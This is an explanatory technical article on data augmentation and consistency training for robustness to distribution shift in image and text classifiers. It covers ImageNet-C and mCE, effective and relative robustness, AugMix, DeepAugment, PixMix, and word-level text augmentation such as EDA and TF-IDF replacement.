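# Data augmentation and consistency training for robustness to distribution shift in vision and language

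## What do augmentation, consistency training and robustness mean, and how is robustness measured?

Data augmentation means training a machine-learning model on randomly altered copies of its training examples, such as a mirrored or slightly rotated photograph, or a sentence with one word swapped for another. Consistency training adds a penalty that pushes the model towards the same output for an example and its altered copy. Augmentation goes back at least to the mid-1990s, when image-recognition networks needed more labelled images than were available, so researchers made more by shifting, rotating and skewing the ones they had. They wanted to keep the networks from fitting the quirks of a small training set. Researchers now also have a more ambitious aim, which is for the model to keep working on data unlike its training data. They disagree about how far either technique achieves this,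 partly because they measure it in different ways.

### Training data, test data and distribution shift

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, such as a photograph or a product review, and returns one label y from a fixed list. Training needs labelled examples and a loss L, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. Plain training adjusts the model until the average loss over the n training examples is small:

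minimise (1/n) × [L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

This is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Researchers then measure accuracy on test examples held out from training. This is in-distribution accuracy if the examples come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy if they come from a different source. A distribution shift is the difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. The formula above includes only the training data, so any feature that predicts the label there lowers the loss, whether or not it predicts the label elsewhere.

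When a hospital replaces its scanner with one from another manufacturer, the diseases stay the same, but the contrast and processing of the images change. In *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024) divided each of seven public sets of X-ray, CT and MRI scans by manufacturer, trained networks on one part and tested them on both. They measured performance by AUC, where 1 is perfect separation of sick from healthy and 0.5 is chance. For tumours in prostate MRI, networks trained on Siemens scans averaged 0.791 on other Siemens scans but 0.505, about chance, on scans from other makers. In the opposite direction the loss was 0.035. CT networks lost 0.02 on average, which Guo and colleagues attributed to the standardised way in which CT machines acquire images, and in three settings the networks did slightly better on the unfamiliar scanner.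 Knowing that the scanner has changed is therefore of little help in predicting how much accuracy will fall.

The same effect appears in digital pathology, where a scanner photographs slides of stained tissue. *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021) tested detectors of dividing cells in breast cancer. Their average F1 score, which combines the share of dividing cells found with the share of detections that are correct, was 0.683 when training and test images came from the same scanner and 0.325 when the training images came from one different scanner.

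Those detectors are old, and pathologists now have foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on big collections of slides. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, still found scanner bias in them. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) measures the problem in seven such models with a robustness index, based on each tissue image's nearest neighbours in the model's internal representation. The index is SO / (SO + OS), where SO is the number of neighbours with the same diagnosis from another hospital and OS is the number with another diagnosis from the same hospital. Before any correction, the seven models ranged from 0.470 to 0.861. At 0.470, neighbours that share only the hospital slightly outnumber those that share only the diagnosis.

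A text classifier that predicts star ratings might, for example, be trained only on reviews of kitchen appliances. "Quiet" is praise for a dishwasher but probably a complaint about headphones, and the classifier would have had no chance to learn that. Robustness researchers often use review data from *WILDS*, a benchmark of real-life shifts that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled. In these data, the shift is between reviewers rather than products. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) describes a training set of about a million Amazon reviews by 5,008 customers and a test set of reviews by 1,334 other customers. The score is the accuracy for the customer at the tenth percentile, so a good average does not make up for poor results on unusual writers. In Camelyon17, another WILDS dataset, the shift is between hospitals, with tissue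 images from three hospitals for training, a fourth for validation and a fifth for the final test.

### What augmentation and consistency training add to plain training

Augmentation replaces or supplements a labelled example (x, y) with (t(x), y), where t is a random alteration meant to leave the correct label unchanged. Consistency training adds a consistency loss, a penalty D on the difference between the model's outputs for x and t(x). Augmentation needs the label y, but the consistency loss does not, so it also works on unlabelled data, which are usually far cheaper to collect.

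The two often appear together in one objective:

L(f(x), y) + λ × D(f(x), f(t(x)))

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) uses a loss of this form, with two altered copies instead of one. The labelled term is still needed, because a model that gives the same output for every input has a consistency loss of zero but is useless.

Both methods depend on t being label-preserving, meaning that it leaves the correct label unchanged. A mirrored photograph of a dog still shows a dog, but a mirrored letter "b" is a "d". When t changes the correct label, augmentation adds a mislabelled example to the training data, and consistency training penalises the model for distinguishing two inputs that should have different labels.

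An alteration can also preserve the label without improving robustness. Guo and colleagues added random noise to their training scans and saw no gain on the other manufacturer's images. Such noise probably has little in common with the differences between manufacturers' scans.

Consistency can be measured in testing as well as encouraged by a training penalty. *SCORPION* (2025) introduces a dataset in which several scanners have imaged the same tissue, which makes it possible to test directly whether a model's output changes with the scanner. If the scanners had imaged different patients, differences between the patients might account for part of the gap. To make outputs more consistent across scanners, the paper proposes combining augmentation with a consistency loss. A model can give the same wrong output for every scanner, so consistency should be reported alongside accuracy.

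Adversarial training is training on inputs to which an algorithm has added small changes, computed against the current model so as to cause as much error as possible. Hendrycks and Mu's paper describes it as costly: training time tends to rise about tenfold, and accuracy on unaltered images falls substantially. It also aims at a different kind of robustness from most augmentation. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, separate the two kinds by formula. Corruption robustness is an average over a set C of corruptions c, low-level degradations of the image such as blur or fog:

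average over c in C of P[f(c(x)) = y]

Adversarial robustness is a minimum over every small change δ within some budget b:

minimum over ‖δ‖ < b of P[f(x + δ) = y]

Average accuracy is the natural measure of robustness to problems like a dirty camera lens, which degrades all images regardless of which model will classify them. Minimum accuracy matters when somebody is trying to fool the model.

### Synthetic shifts, natural shifts and ImageNet-C

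Researchers make a synthetic shift by altering existing test inputs with a program. A natural shift uses unaltered test data from another source, place, time or style. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) makes this distinction for images. Its natural shifts include ImageNetV2, a later re-collection of the test set of ImageNet, the standard image benchmark with 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images. People classify the old and new test images about equally well, so when a network does worse on the new ones, the labels are not the cause.

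Synthetic shifts are easy to produce, their strength is adjustable, and the altered images keep the correct labels of the originals. However, Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic shifts is often a poor predictor of robustness to natural ones.

The best-known synthetic test is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich built by applying 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation images:

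- noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruptions comes at five severities, which makes 75 test conditions. The benchmark's rule is that models should not be trained on these corruptions, since a network can memorise the ones it trained on and still fail on others. For tuning, the benchmark supplies four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation).

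Fog usually hides an object more than a change of brightness does, so a raw average over corruption types would mix hard tests with easy ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of AlexNet, a network from 2012. Write E(f, c, s) for the error rate of network f on corruption c at severity s. The corruption error is

CE(f, c) = [E(f, c, 1) + … + E(f, c, 5)] / [E(AlexNet, c, 1) + … + E(AlexNet, c, 5)]

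and the mean corruption error, mCE, is the average of the 15 values:

mCE(f) = (1/15) × [CE(f, c₁) + … + CE(f, c₁₅)]

mCE is a ratio of errors, not an error rate. Papers report it as a percentage relative to AlexNet's error, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that is the standard test model in this literature, has an mCE of 76.7. Its corruption errors range from 57 for brightness to 89 for frosted glass.

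A one-point difference in mCE between two papers may mean nothing, because research groups have used slightly different pipelines for the test. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes these differences and reports the unscaled average error next to the mCE.

### Why OOD accuracy alone misleads

ResNet-50 misclassifies 23.9% of clean ImageNet images and AlexNet 43.5%. ResNet-50 therefore makes 55% as many errors as AlexNet on clean images, but about 77% as many on corrupted ones, so its lead shrinks under corruption. To compare how much networks deteriorate, Hendrycks and Dietterich use relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error before taking the ratio. ResNet-50 scores 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet. Image networks became much more robust between 2012 and ResNet-50 as measured by plain mCE, but relative mCE indicates that they mainly became more accurate, with little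 change in robustness.

Taori and colleagues illustrate the same difficulty with two models. Model A has 80% accuracy on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, while Model B has 90% and 76%. B has the higher OOD accuracy, but it lost 14 points to the shift and A lost only 5, so B's lead shrank from 10 points to 1. The size of the drop is also an unreliable measure, because a model that guesses at random shows no drop.

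Their solution is to ask what an ordinary model with the same in-distribution accuracy would score on the shifted data. They took 78 ImageNet networks that nobody had trained with robustness in mind, and plotted each one's accuracy on the shifted test set against its accuracy on the standard one. The points lie close to a line, for ImageNetV2 almost exactly on it. That line is β, the baseline. To fit it they first convert each accuracy a into log(a / (1 − a)), which spreads out the values near 100%: on this scale a step from 90% to 95% counts for about as much as a step from 65% to 80%. Effective robustness is the height of a model above the line:

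ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set and acc₂ accuracy on the shifted one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary models at 80% score 66% under the shift, and ordinary models at 90% score 79%. Then

ρ(A) = 75 − 66 = +9 points
ρ(B) = 76 − 79 = −3 points

Under the shift, model A is much more accurate than its modest in-distribution accuracy would predict, and model B is slightly less accurate than its own would predict. A model with ρ = 0 may still lose many points to the shift, as many as ordinary models do.

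Effective robustness has a loophole. A training method can raise ρ by ruining in-distribution accuracy, since the line then predicts very little and the model clears it easily. Taori and colleagues close the loophole with a further measure, relative robustness, which compares a model f′ trained with the method to the same model f trained without it:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

The table applies both measures to three imaginary training methods, on the same invented line.

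| Effect of the method | Before (standard / shifted) | After (standard / shifted) | τ | ρ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns model B into model A | 90% / 76% | 80% / 75% | −1 | +9 |
| Moves an ordinary model along the line | 80% / 66% | 90% / 79% | +13 | 0 |
| Lifts an ordinary model above the line | 80% / 66% | 82% / 72% | +6 | +4 |

The method in the top row has a high ρ but isn't worth using, because the model it produces is worse on both test sets. This happens in practice. Taori and colleagues report an average ρ of +4.3 points and an average τ of −8.5 points for adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, tested on the hardest of several near-identical video frames. The middle row is a real gain for the user, but any other way of reaching 90%, such as using a larger network, would have produced the same gain, so it is not evidence that the method deals with the shift. Both numbers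 are positive only in the bottom row, where the model does better on the shifted data than it did before, and better than its new in-distribution accuracy explains.

Relative robustness is easier to measure than effective robustness because it takes only two training runs, one with the method and one without. Effective robustness requires testing many ordinary models on the same pair of test sets, and their results must follow a recognisable trend, which does not always happen. ImageNet-A, for example, consists of images that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Weaker networks score near chance on it, while above ResNet-50's level each additional percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A, so Taori and colleagues had to fit the line in two pieces. They also warn that under other shifts the baseline may depend on more than in-distribution accuracy, for example on the network's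 architecture. Using a single line would then attribute the architecture's effect to the training method.

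## How are training images altered, and how does AugMix work?

Nearly every image classifier trains on random crops and horizontal flips, which leave the label unchanged. For ImageNet, researchers cut out a random part of each photograph and rescale it to 224 × 224 pixels. Images in CIFAR-10, a widely used set of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, are only 32 × 32 pixels, so researchers add a blank border and cut a 32 × 32 window out of the enlarged image, which moves the object by a few pixels. The baselines in this literature, usually labelled "standard" training, already include crops and flips, so the gains from the methods below are additional to the gains from these two.

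### Covering, adding noise and blending pairs

Cutout paints over a randomly placed square with the average colour of the dataset and keeps the label. If the square hides a dog's head, the network has to recognise the dog from the rest of the image. In *CutMix*, Yun, Han and colleagues (2019) mapped the image regions that networks relied on and found that Cutout made a network use less distinctive parts, such as the belly of a Saint Bernard.

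Another option is Gaussian noise, which adds a separate random number to every pixel. Lopes, Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network this way in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (2019). It made 11% fewer errors on corrupted images, but its accuracy on clean images fell from 96.2% to 94.1%. Nearly all the gain was on the three noise corruptions in the test. Across the other twelve, errors fell by only 0.5%.

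Their own method, Patch Gaussian, adds the noise only inside a random square, leaving the rest of the image intact. Enlarging the square makes the method more like adding noise to the whole image, while strengthening the noise makes it more like Cutout, because very strong noise wipes out whatever was in the square. On CIFAR-10, squares about 25 pixels wide worked best. With these, the same network reached 96.6% accuracy on clean images and made 20% fewer errors on corrupted ones, or 14% fewer with the noise corruptions left out. The method helped less for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where mCE fell from 75.3 to 71.4 and clean accuracy dropped from 76.4% to 76.0%.

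Gaussian noise is one of the benchmark's 15 corruptions, so using it in training breaks the rule against training on them. The AugMix paper tested the method with uniform noise instead. This still lowered a ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6 to 74.3, but it raised clean error from 23.9% to 24.5%. Uniform noise looks a lot like Gaussian noise, so the substitution only partly solves the problem.

Mixup and CutMix combine two training images and change the label to match. The label becomes a list of class weights, for example (1, 0) for a dog and (0, 1) for a cat. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, blend the two images pixel by pixel, and their labels in the same proportion:

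x̃ = λ × x₁ + (1 − λ) × x₂
ỹ = λ × y₁ + (1 − λ) × y₂

At λ = 0.5 the result looks like a double exposure, and its label is (0.5, 0.5). The method draws λ from a Beta(α, α) distribution. With α = 1, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A small α, such as the 0.2 that Zhang and colleagues used for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, mostly gives values near 0 or 1, so one image usually dominates. The aim is to make the network's output change gradually from one training image to the next. The mixed labels seem to be essential, because blending only images of the same class did not produce the gains.

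CutMix pastes a rectangle from the second image onto the first and weights the two labels by the area each image covers. Yun and colleagues wanted to keep the benefit of Cutout without wasting pixels on a blank square. To cover a share 1 − λ of the image, the rectangle needs sides √(1 − λ) times as long as the image's. At λ = 0.6, each side is about 63% as long as the image's, so the rectangle covers 40% of the image and the label is 0.6 dog and 0.4 cat.

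Yun and colleagues compared these methods on ImageNet. ResNet-50 had a clean error of 23.68% with crops and flips alone, 22.93% with Cutout, 22.58% with mixup and 21.40% with CutMix. They trained for 300 epochs (passes through the training data) and reported each network's best result during training, which probably makes all four error rates slightly too low. Training length matters a lot for these methods. Zhang and colleagues found that mixup lowered ResNet-50's error by 0.2 points after 90 epochs and by 1.5 points after 200.

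### AutoAugment and RandAugment

AutoAugment and RandAugment chain simple operations such as rotating, shearing, shifting, posterising (reducing the number of colour levels) and solarising (inverting the bright pixels). The altered image keeps its original label. In AutoAugment, a reinforcement-learning algorithm searches for short sequences of operations that give high accuracy on held-out images, and sets a probability and a strength for each operation. During training, each image gets one of these sequences at random.

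The search takes a lot of computation, so researchers usually run it with a small network on a small dataset and reuse the result elsewhere. *RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) found that this can be unreliable because the best distortion strength depends on the size of both the network and the dataset. Larger networks and larger training sets both did best with stronger distortion. The result for training sets is surprising, since a small dataset should need more protection against overfitting. Cubuk and colleagues suggest that heavy distortion may leave too little signal in a small dataset, but they did not test this explanation.

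RandAugment picks N operations from a list of 14, each with equal probability, and applies them all at one shared strength M. With N = 2 there are only 14² = 196 possible sequences. Instead of running a separate search, the user tries a few values of N and M. On ImageNet, RandAugment raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.3% to 77.6%, the same as AutoAugment. On EfficientNet-B7, a larger network, it reached 85.0% against AutoAugment's 84.4%. AutoAugment's search seems to add little over choosing operations at random, at least for in-distribution accuracy.

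### Do gains on clean images carry over to corrupted ones?

CIFAR-10-C applies the ImageNet-C corruptions to CIFAR-10's test images. The score is usually the average error, without scaling by AlexNet's error. The AugMix paper reports clean and corrupted error for four network architectures, and the table gives the averages across them.

| Training method | Clean CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-10-C error |
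|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips only | 5.4% | 29.0% |
| Cutout | 4.9% | 30.2% |
| CutMix | 5.0% | 30.3% |
| AutoAugment, without operations that overlap with the corruptions | 5.0% | 26.0% |
| mixup | 5.2% | 23.5% |
| AugMix | 5.1% | 12.5% |

Cutout and CutMix lower clean error but raise corrupted error. Anyone choosing a method by clean error would pick Cutout, which has more than twice AugMix's error on corrupted images. Cutout and CutMix probably raise corrupted error because they leave most of the image sharp, so the network can still rely on fine detail that noise and blur destroy. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues tested this by adding regular wave patterns to the test images. Fine patterns pushed the baseline's error above 80%, and the Cutout network was similarly fragile, while the AugMix network was far more robust.

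The harm from Cutout and CutMix is small, though, and other experiments do not always reproduce it. On one of the four networks, a Wide ResNet, Cutout left corrupted error almost unchanged (26.9% to 26.8%). Lopes and colleagues found no change on their own Wide ResNet with a 16-pixel square, but about 27% more errors with a different square size. On another architecture, the 16-pixel square led to 9% fewer errors. In *PixMix*, Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021) measured slight improvements on ImageNet, where mCE fell from 78.2 to 76.9 with Cutout and to 77.8 with CutMix. It is safer to conclude that the two methods do not reliably help against corruptions than that they do harm.

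### AugMix step by step

A long chain of operations gives varied images, but it can also distort a photograph beyond recognition. AugMix gets its variety from several short chains instead, and blends their results with the original. It makes an altered copy as follows:

1. Draw three mixing weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ from a Dirichlet(1, 1, 1) distribution. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and every such combination is equally likely.
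2. Build three chains. For each one, draw three operations at random and use the first, the first two or all three, with equal probability. Each operation that comes in degrees gets a random severity, such as a rotation by 2° or by −15°.
3. Apply each chain separately to the original image, and add up the three results pixel by pixel, using the mixing weights.
4. Draw a number m from a Beta(1, 1) distribution, which makes every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, and blend the mixture with the original.

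As a formula:

x_aug = w₁ × chain₁(x) + w₂ × chain₂(x) + w₃ × chain₃(x)
x_augmix = m × x + (1 − m) × x_aug

Suppose the three chains have weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and m is 0.4. The final image is 40% original, and the chains contribute 30%, 18% and 12%. If one chain ruins the picture, blending dilutes the damage. This resembles mixup, but all the blended images come from the same photograph, so the label can stay the same.

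AugMix uses the operations on AutoAugment's list, except for contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout, which might overlap with the corruptions in ImageNet-C. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues also used no noise or blur, so the network is not trained on the test corruptions. They warn that carelessly chosen operations can change an image's correct label. For example, a colour swap can turn one kind of bird into another.

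### The consistency loss

For each training image, AugMix makes two altered copies, and the network produces three lists of class probabilities: p₀ for the original, and p₁ and p₂ for the copies. The objective is

L(p₀, y) + λ × JS(p₀, p₁, p₂)

Here λ is again the weight of the penalty, not mixup's λ. Only the original image meets the label directly. The copies affect training through JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far the three predictions lie from their average M:

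M = (p₀ + p₁ + p₂) / 3
JS = (1/3) × [KL(p₀, M) + KL(p₁, M) + KL(p₂, M)]

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. KL(p, M) is the sum, over all classes, of the class's probability in p times the natural logarithm of the ratio of that probability to the class's probability in M.

Take two classes, dog and cat, and suppose the network outputs (0.9, 0.1) for the original, (0.6, 0.4) for the first copy and (0.3, 0.7) for the second. The average is M = (0.6, 0.4), and the three terms are

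KL(p₀, M) = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.226
KL(p₁, M) = 0
KL(p₂, M) = 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.6) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.4) ≈ 0.184

JS ≈ (0.226 + 0 + 0.184) / 3 ≈ 0.137

The unit is the nat, because the logarithms are natural ones.

The penalty treats the three predictions alike, so it would fall to zero even if the network reached agreement by lowering its prediction for the original to (0.6, 0.4) and raising the second copy's to match. The labelled term discourages this. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability for the correct class, this term would rise from 0.105 to 0.511 if the original's probability of being a dog fell from 0.9 to 0.6. Training on both terms therefore favours moving the copies' predictions towards a confident, correct one.

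The KL divergence between two predictions has no upper limit, so a single badly distorted copy could dominate a training step. The Jensen-Shannon divergence cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of classes, about 0.69 in this example. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues also tried the loss with one altered copy, which worked less well, and with three, which added very little. The PixMix paper reports a drawback, which is that the loss requires at least three times the normal memory per batch.

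### What each part of AugMix contributes

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet with different combinations of variety, mixing and the consistency loss to separate their effects. CIFAR-100-C is the corrupted version of CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes.

| Training method | CIFAR-10-C error | CIFAR-100-C error |
|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips only | 26.9% | 53.3% |
| One random chain of operations | 17.0% | 43.6% |
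| One random chain, with the consistency loss | 14.7% | 40.8% |
| Mixed chains, without the consistency loss | 13.1% | 39.8% |
| Mixed chains with the consistency loss (AugMix) | 11.2% | 35.9% |

Most of AugMix's improvement in these experiments comes from its random operations, although the method is often cited as a success for consistency training. On CIFAR-10-C, a single chain of operations accounts for 9.9 of the total 15.7 points. Mixing several chains adds 3.5 to 3.9 points, depending on whether the consistency loss is used, and the loss itself adds 1.9 to 2.3. The loss adds more on CIFAR-100-C, up to 3.9 points.

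More mixing can increase error. When the researchers added mixup to AugMix, the CIFAR-10-C error went back up to 13.3%. They suspect this happened because the blended images more often looked like another class.

On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) from 80.6 to 68.4, a relative drop of about 15%. Error on clean images fell from 23.9% to 22.4%, a relative drop of about 6%. Performance improved on all 15 corruptions, most for contrast (79 to 58) and motion blur (84 to 66) and least for brightness (65 to 58).

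The AugMix network trained for 180 epochs, twice the standard 90, so some of the gain could come from the extra training. This is unlikely for clean error, since Zhang and colleagues saw no improvement in an ordinary ResNet-50 between 90 and 200 epochs, but they did not test corrupted images.

In the same ImageNet-C comparison, AutoAugment without the overlapping operations reached 72.7, and a version with randomly chosen sequences reached 76.1, where lower is better. The random version was far better on CIFAR-10-C, with 17.0% error against 23.9% on the Wide ResNet, so choosing between the two by their CIFAR-10-C results would have led to using the worse one on ImageNet.

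### Changing the texture: style transfer, DeepAugment and PixMix

Networks trained on ImageNet rely heavily on surface texture, which rotations and shifts leave mostly unchanged. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) introduced Stylized-ImageNet to reduce this reliance. Its images are made by style transfer, in which a network repaints a photograph in the style of an artwork. A repainted cat keeps its outline but loses the texture of its fur, and the label stays "cat", so a network trained on these images has to learn more about shape.

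Style transfer tends to lower clean accuracy. In the AugMix paper's comparison, it reduced mCE to 73.3 but raised clean error from 23.9% to 27.2%. Combining it with AugMix gave an mCE of 64.9 and a clean error of 25.2%, which was better than AugMix alone on corrupted images but not on clean ones.

DeepAugment, by Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, produces its distortions by damaging a neural network. It uses two existing networks that take an image as input and give an image as output: EDSR, which sharpens and enlarges photographs, and CAE, which compresses them. Undamaged, they return something close to the original picture. DeepAugment interferes in two places:

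1. It takes the network's weights and applies a random selection of changes, such as setting some to zero, reversing their sign or flipping their arrangement. A new selection follows after about every 20 images.
2. While an image passes through the network, it also distorts the activations, the intermediate values between layers, for example by flipping them or reversing the sign of a random part.

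The output is a strangely coloured, smeared or grainy version of the photograph that a person can still recognise. DeepAugment saves one such version of every training image from each network, and the classifier trains on these together with the originals and their labels. The two networks don't have to perform their original tasks well. A variant called Noise2Net uses small, untrained networks with random weights that are redrawn for every batch. It did slightly better than either EDSR or CAE on ImageNet-R, a test set of drawings, toys and other renditions.

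Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues compared several methods on ImageNet-C, all with a ResNet-50. Their baseline mCE is 76.7, while the AugMix paper's is 80.6, so the figures in the table are comparable only with each other.

| Training method | Clean error | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips only | 23.9% | 76.7 |
| Style transfer | 25.4% | 69.3 |
| AugMix | 22.5% | 65.3 |
| DeepAugment | 23.3% | 60.4 |
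| DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2% | 53.6 |

The combination lowers mCE by 23 points but slightly raises clean error. On a larger network, ResNeXt-101, it reached an mCE of 44.5. The same architecture scored 51.7 after pretraining on about a billion Instagram images, roughly a thousand times as much labelled data.

Much of DeepAugment's lead over AugMix comes from the noise corruptions. DeepAugment's corruption errors for the three noise types fall from about 82 to 49, while its error for zoom blur falls only from 80 to 76. On the twelve other corruptions, DeepAugment's average error is 63.2 and AugMix's is 64.9, so most of the five-point gap disappears. The PixMix paper, which shares some researchers with DeepAugment, classes augmentation with EDSR and Noise2Net as noise-based and compares such methods separately, because they can resemble the test corruptions, which gives them an unfair advantage.

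PixMix blends training photographs with pictures that have nothing to do with the classes. Its collection consists of 14,230 fractals from an art website and 4,700 feature visualisations, which are images optimised to produce the strongest possible response in one part of a neural network. The procedure is short:

1. Start with the training image or, half of the time, with a copy altered by one simple operation.
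2. Choose at random how many rounds of mixing to do, from none to four.
3. In each round, take either a picture from the collection or a freshly altered copy of the training image, and blend it in by addition or multiplication with random weights.

The blended image keeps the photograph's label because the fractal doesn't belong to any class. Unlike in AugMix, the blending weights don't have to add up to 1.

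Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues report that PixMix lowered ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C from 78.2 to 65.8 and its clean error from 23.9% to 22.6%. AugMix reached an mCE of 71.0 in the same comparison, but they trained it without its consistency loss to save memory. Their result shows that PixMix is the better augmentation, but not whether it beats the complete AugMix, which lowered mCE by 11 to 12 points in the other two papers, about as much as PixMix did here.

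They also tried different picture collections on CIFAR-100-C, where training with only crops and flips gave an error of 50.0%. Using fractals and feature visualisations together reduced this to 30.5%, compared with 34.5% for 300,000 ordinary photographs and 36.2% for computer-drawn overlapping squares. Results were much worse when the researchers used no outside pictures and mixed only altered copies of the training image. Adding some outside structure to the image evidently matters more than which structure is added.

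Some of PixMix's fractals are copyrighted artworks, which makes commercial use of the method questionable. *MoireDB* (2025) raises this objection and proposes replacing the collection with images of interference fringes, the wavy patterns that appear when two fine grids overlap. A formula generates these images, so no artist holds the rights to them.

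## How is text altered without changing its label?

Small changes to an image rarely affect its label, because pixel values are continuous. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog when it is made 1% brighter. Text is discrete, so it cannot be changed in such small steps. No word lies halfway between "good" and "bad", and removing or moving a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Text also has no safe counterpart to flipping an image horizontally.

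Consider an invented ten-word film review, which a sentiment classifier should label as positive:

"The lead is great and the film is not dull."

### Random word edits

The best-known rule-based method is EDA, short for Easy Data Augmentation. Wei and Zou (2019), in *EDA*, proposed four operations and applied one of them, chosen at random, to make each altered copy:

- Synonym replacement exchanges n words for synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database.
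- Random insertion takes a synonym of a word in the sentence and puts it in a random position, n times.
- Random swap exchanges the positions of two words, n times.
- Random deletion removes each word with probability α.

The number of edits is n = α × l, where l is the sentence's length in words, so long sentences get more edits than short ones. With α = 0.1, the review gets one edit. The table shows a lucky and an unlucky result for each operation.

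| Operation | Harmless result | Harmful result |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym replacement | The star is great and the film is not dull | The lead is large and the film is not dull |
| Random insertion | The lead is great and the movie film is not dull | The lead is great and the boring film is not dull |
| Random swap | The lead is great the and film is not dull | The lead is dull and the film is not great |
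| Random deletion | The lead great and the film is not dull | The lead is great and the film is dull |

Synonym replacement keeps the word order but can pick a synonym in the wrong sense, such as "large" for "great". In Wei and Zou's example, "back roads" became "backward road". Longpre, Wang and DuBois (2020), in *How Effective is Task-Agnostic Data Augmentation for Pretrained Transformers?*, added a rule that the synonym must be the same part of speech, so the verb in "to back the government" cannot become "rear". The rule would still allow "large" for "great", since both are adjectives.

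Insertion keeps all the original words in order. Swapping changes their order, and a single swap can turn the review from praise into criticism. Deletion keeps the order but loses information. At α = 0.1, about one in ten copies made by deletion will lack the word "not".

Wei and Zou found that α = 0.1 worked well for all four operations. Swapping helped less once α reached 0.3, and heavy deletion severely hurt accuracy. Insertion was the least sensitive to α, possibly because it leaves the original sentence in place.

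*AEDA* (Karimi, Rossi and Prati, 2021) keeps every word and inserts only punctuation marks, as in "The lead ; is great and the film , is not dull." On all five datasets compared, classifiers trained on these copies were more accurate than those trained with EDA. Punctuation adds no vocabulary, so new words are probably not the main reason such edits help. Karimi and colleagues suggest that the edits help by shifting words to new positions.

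### Misspellings, uninformative words and templates

Character noise imitates typing errors. *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (2017) describes several types. One swaps two neighbouring letters in each word of four letters or more, leaving the first and last letters in place. It could turn the review "The lead is great and the film is not dull" into "The laed is graet and the flim is not dlul." Another scrambles all the letters in every word, which could turn "not" into "ton". A third replaces one letter per word with its neighbour on the keyboard, so "dull" might become "full". All three change only the spelling, so the label usually becomes wrong only if a typo hides a decisive word or creates a different one.

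The amount of noise matters too. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) left each word clean with 60% probability and applied each of four noise types with 10% probability. It drew new noise in every pass through the data, so the network trained on different misspellings of the same sentence.

TF-IDF replacement exchanges the words that reveal least about a text's topic. TF is a word's frequency in the text, and IDF is higher for words that occur in fewer texts, so the product of the two is high for distinctive words and low for words like "the". Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, replace word wᵢ with probability

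min(p × (C − TFIDF(wᵢ)) / Z, 1)

C is the highest TF-IDF score in the text, and Z is the average of C − TFIDF(wᵢ) over all words in the text. As long as no probability reaches the cap of 1, p is the average share of words replaced. Replacements come from the whole vocabulary, but words that look like keywords are less likely to be chosen.

Suppose "dull" scores 5, "lead" 4, "great" 3, "film" and "not" 1, and the other five words 0. Then C = 5 and Z = 3.6. With p = 0.7, the value that Xie and colleagues used on the topic dataset DBPedia, the method always keeps "dull" and has a 0.7 × 4 / 3.6 ≈ 78% chance of replacing "not". One possible output is "Its lead at great per some page has also dull." The method suits topic classification, where a few keywords often determine the label. It is a poor choice for sentiment because "not" is common, so the method gives it a low score.

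Templates give a person more control. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a tool for testing language models that generates many sentences from one pattern. The review could become "The {role} is great and the film is not {negative adjective}", which yields "The director is great and the film is not slow." Only the words in the slots vary, so the labels are as reliable as the word lists. CheckList also alters existing texts, for example by replacing one person's name or one city with another.

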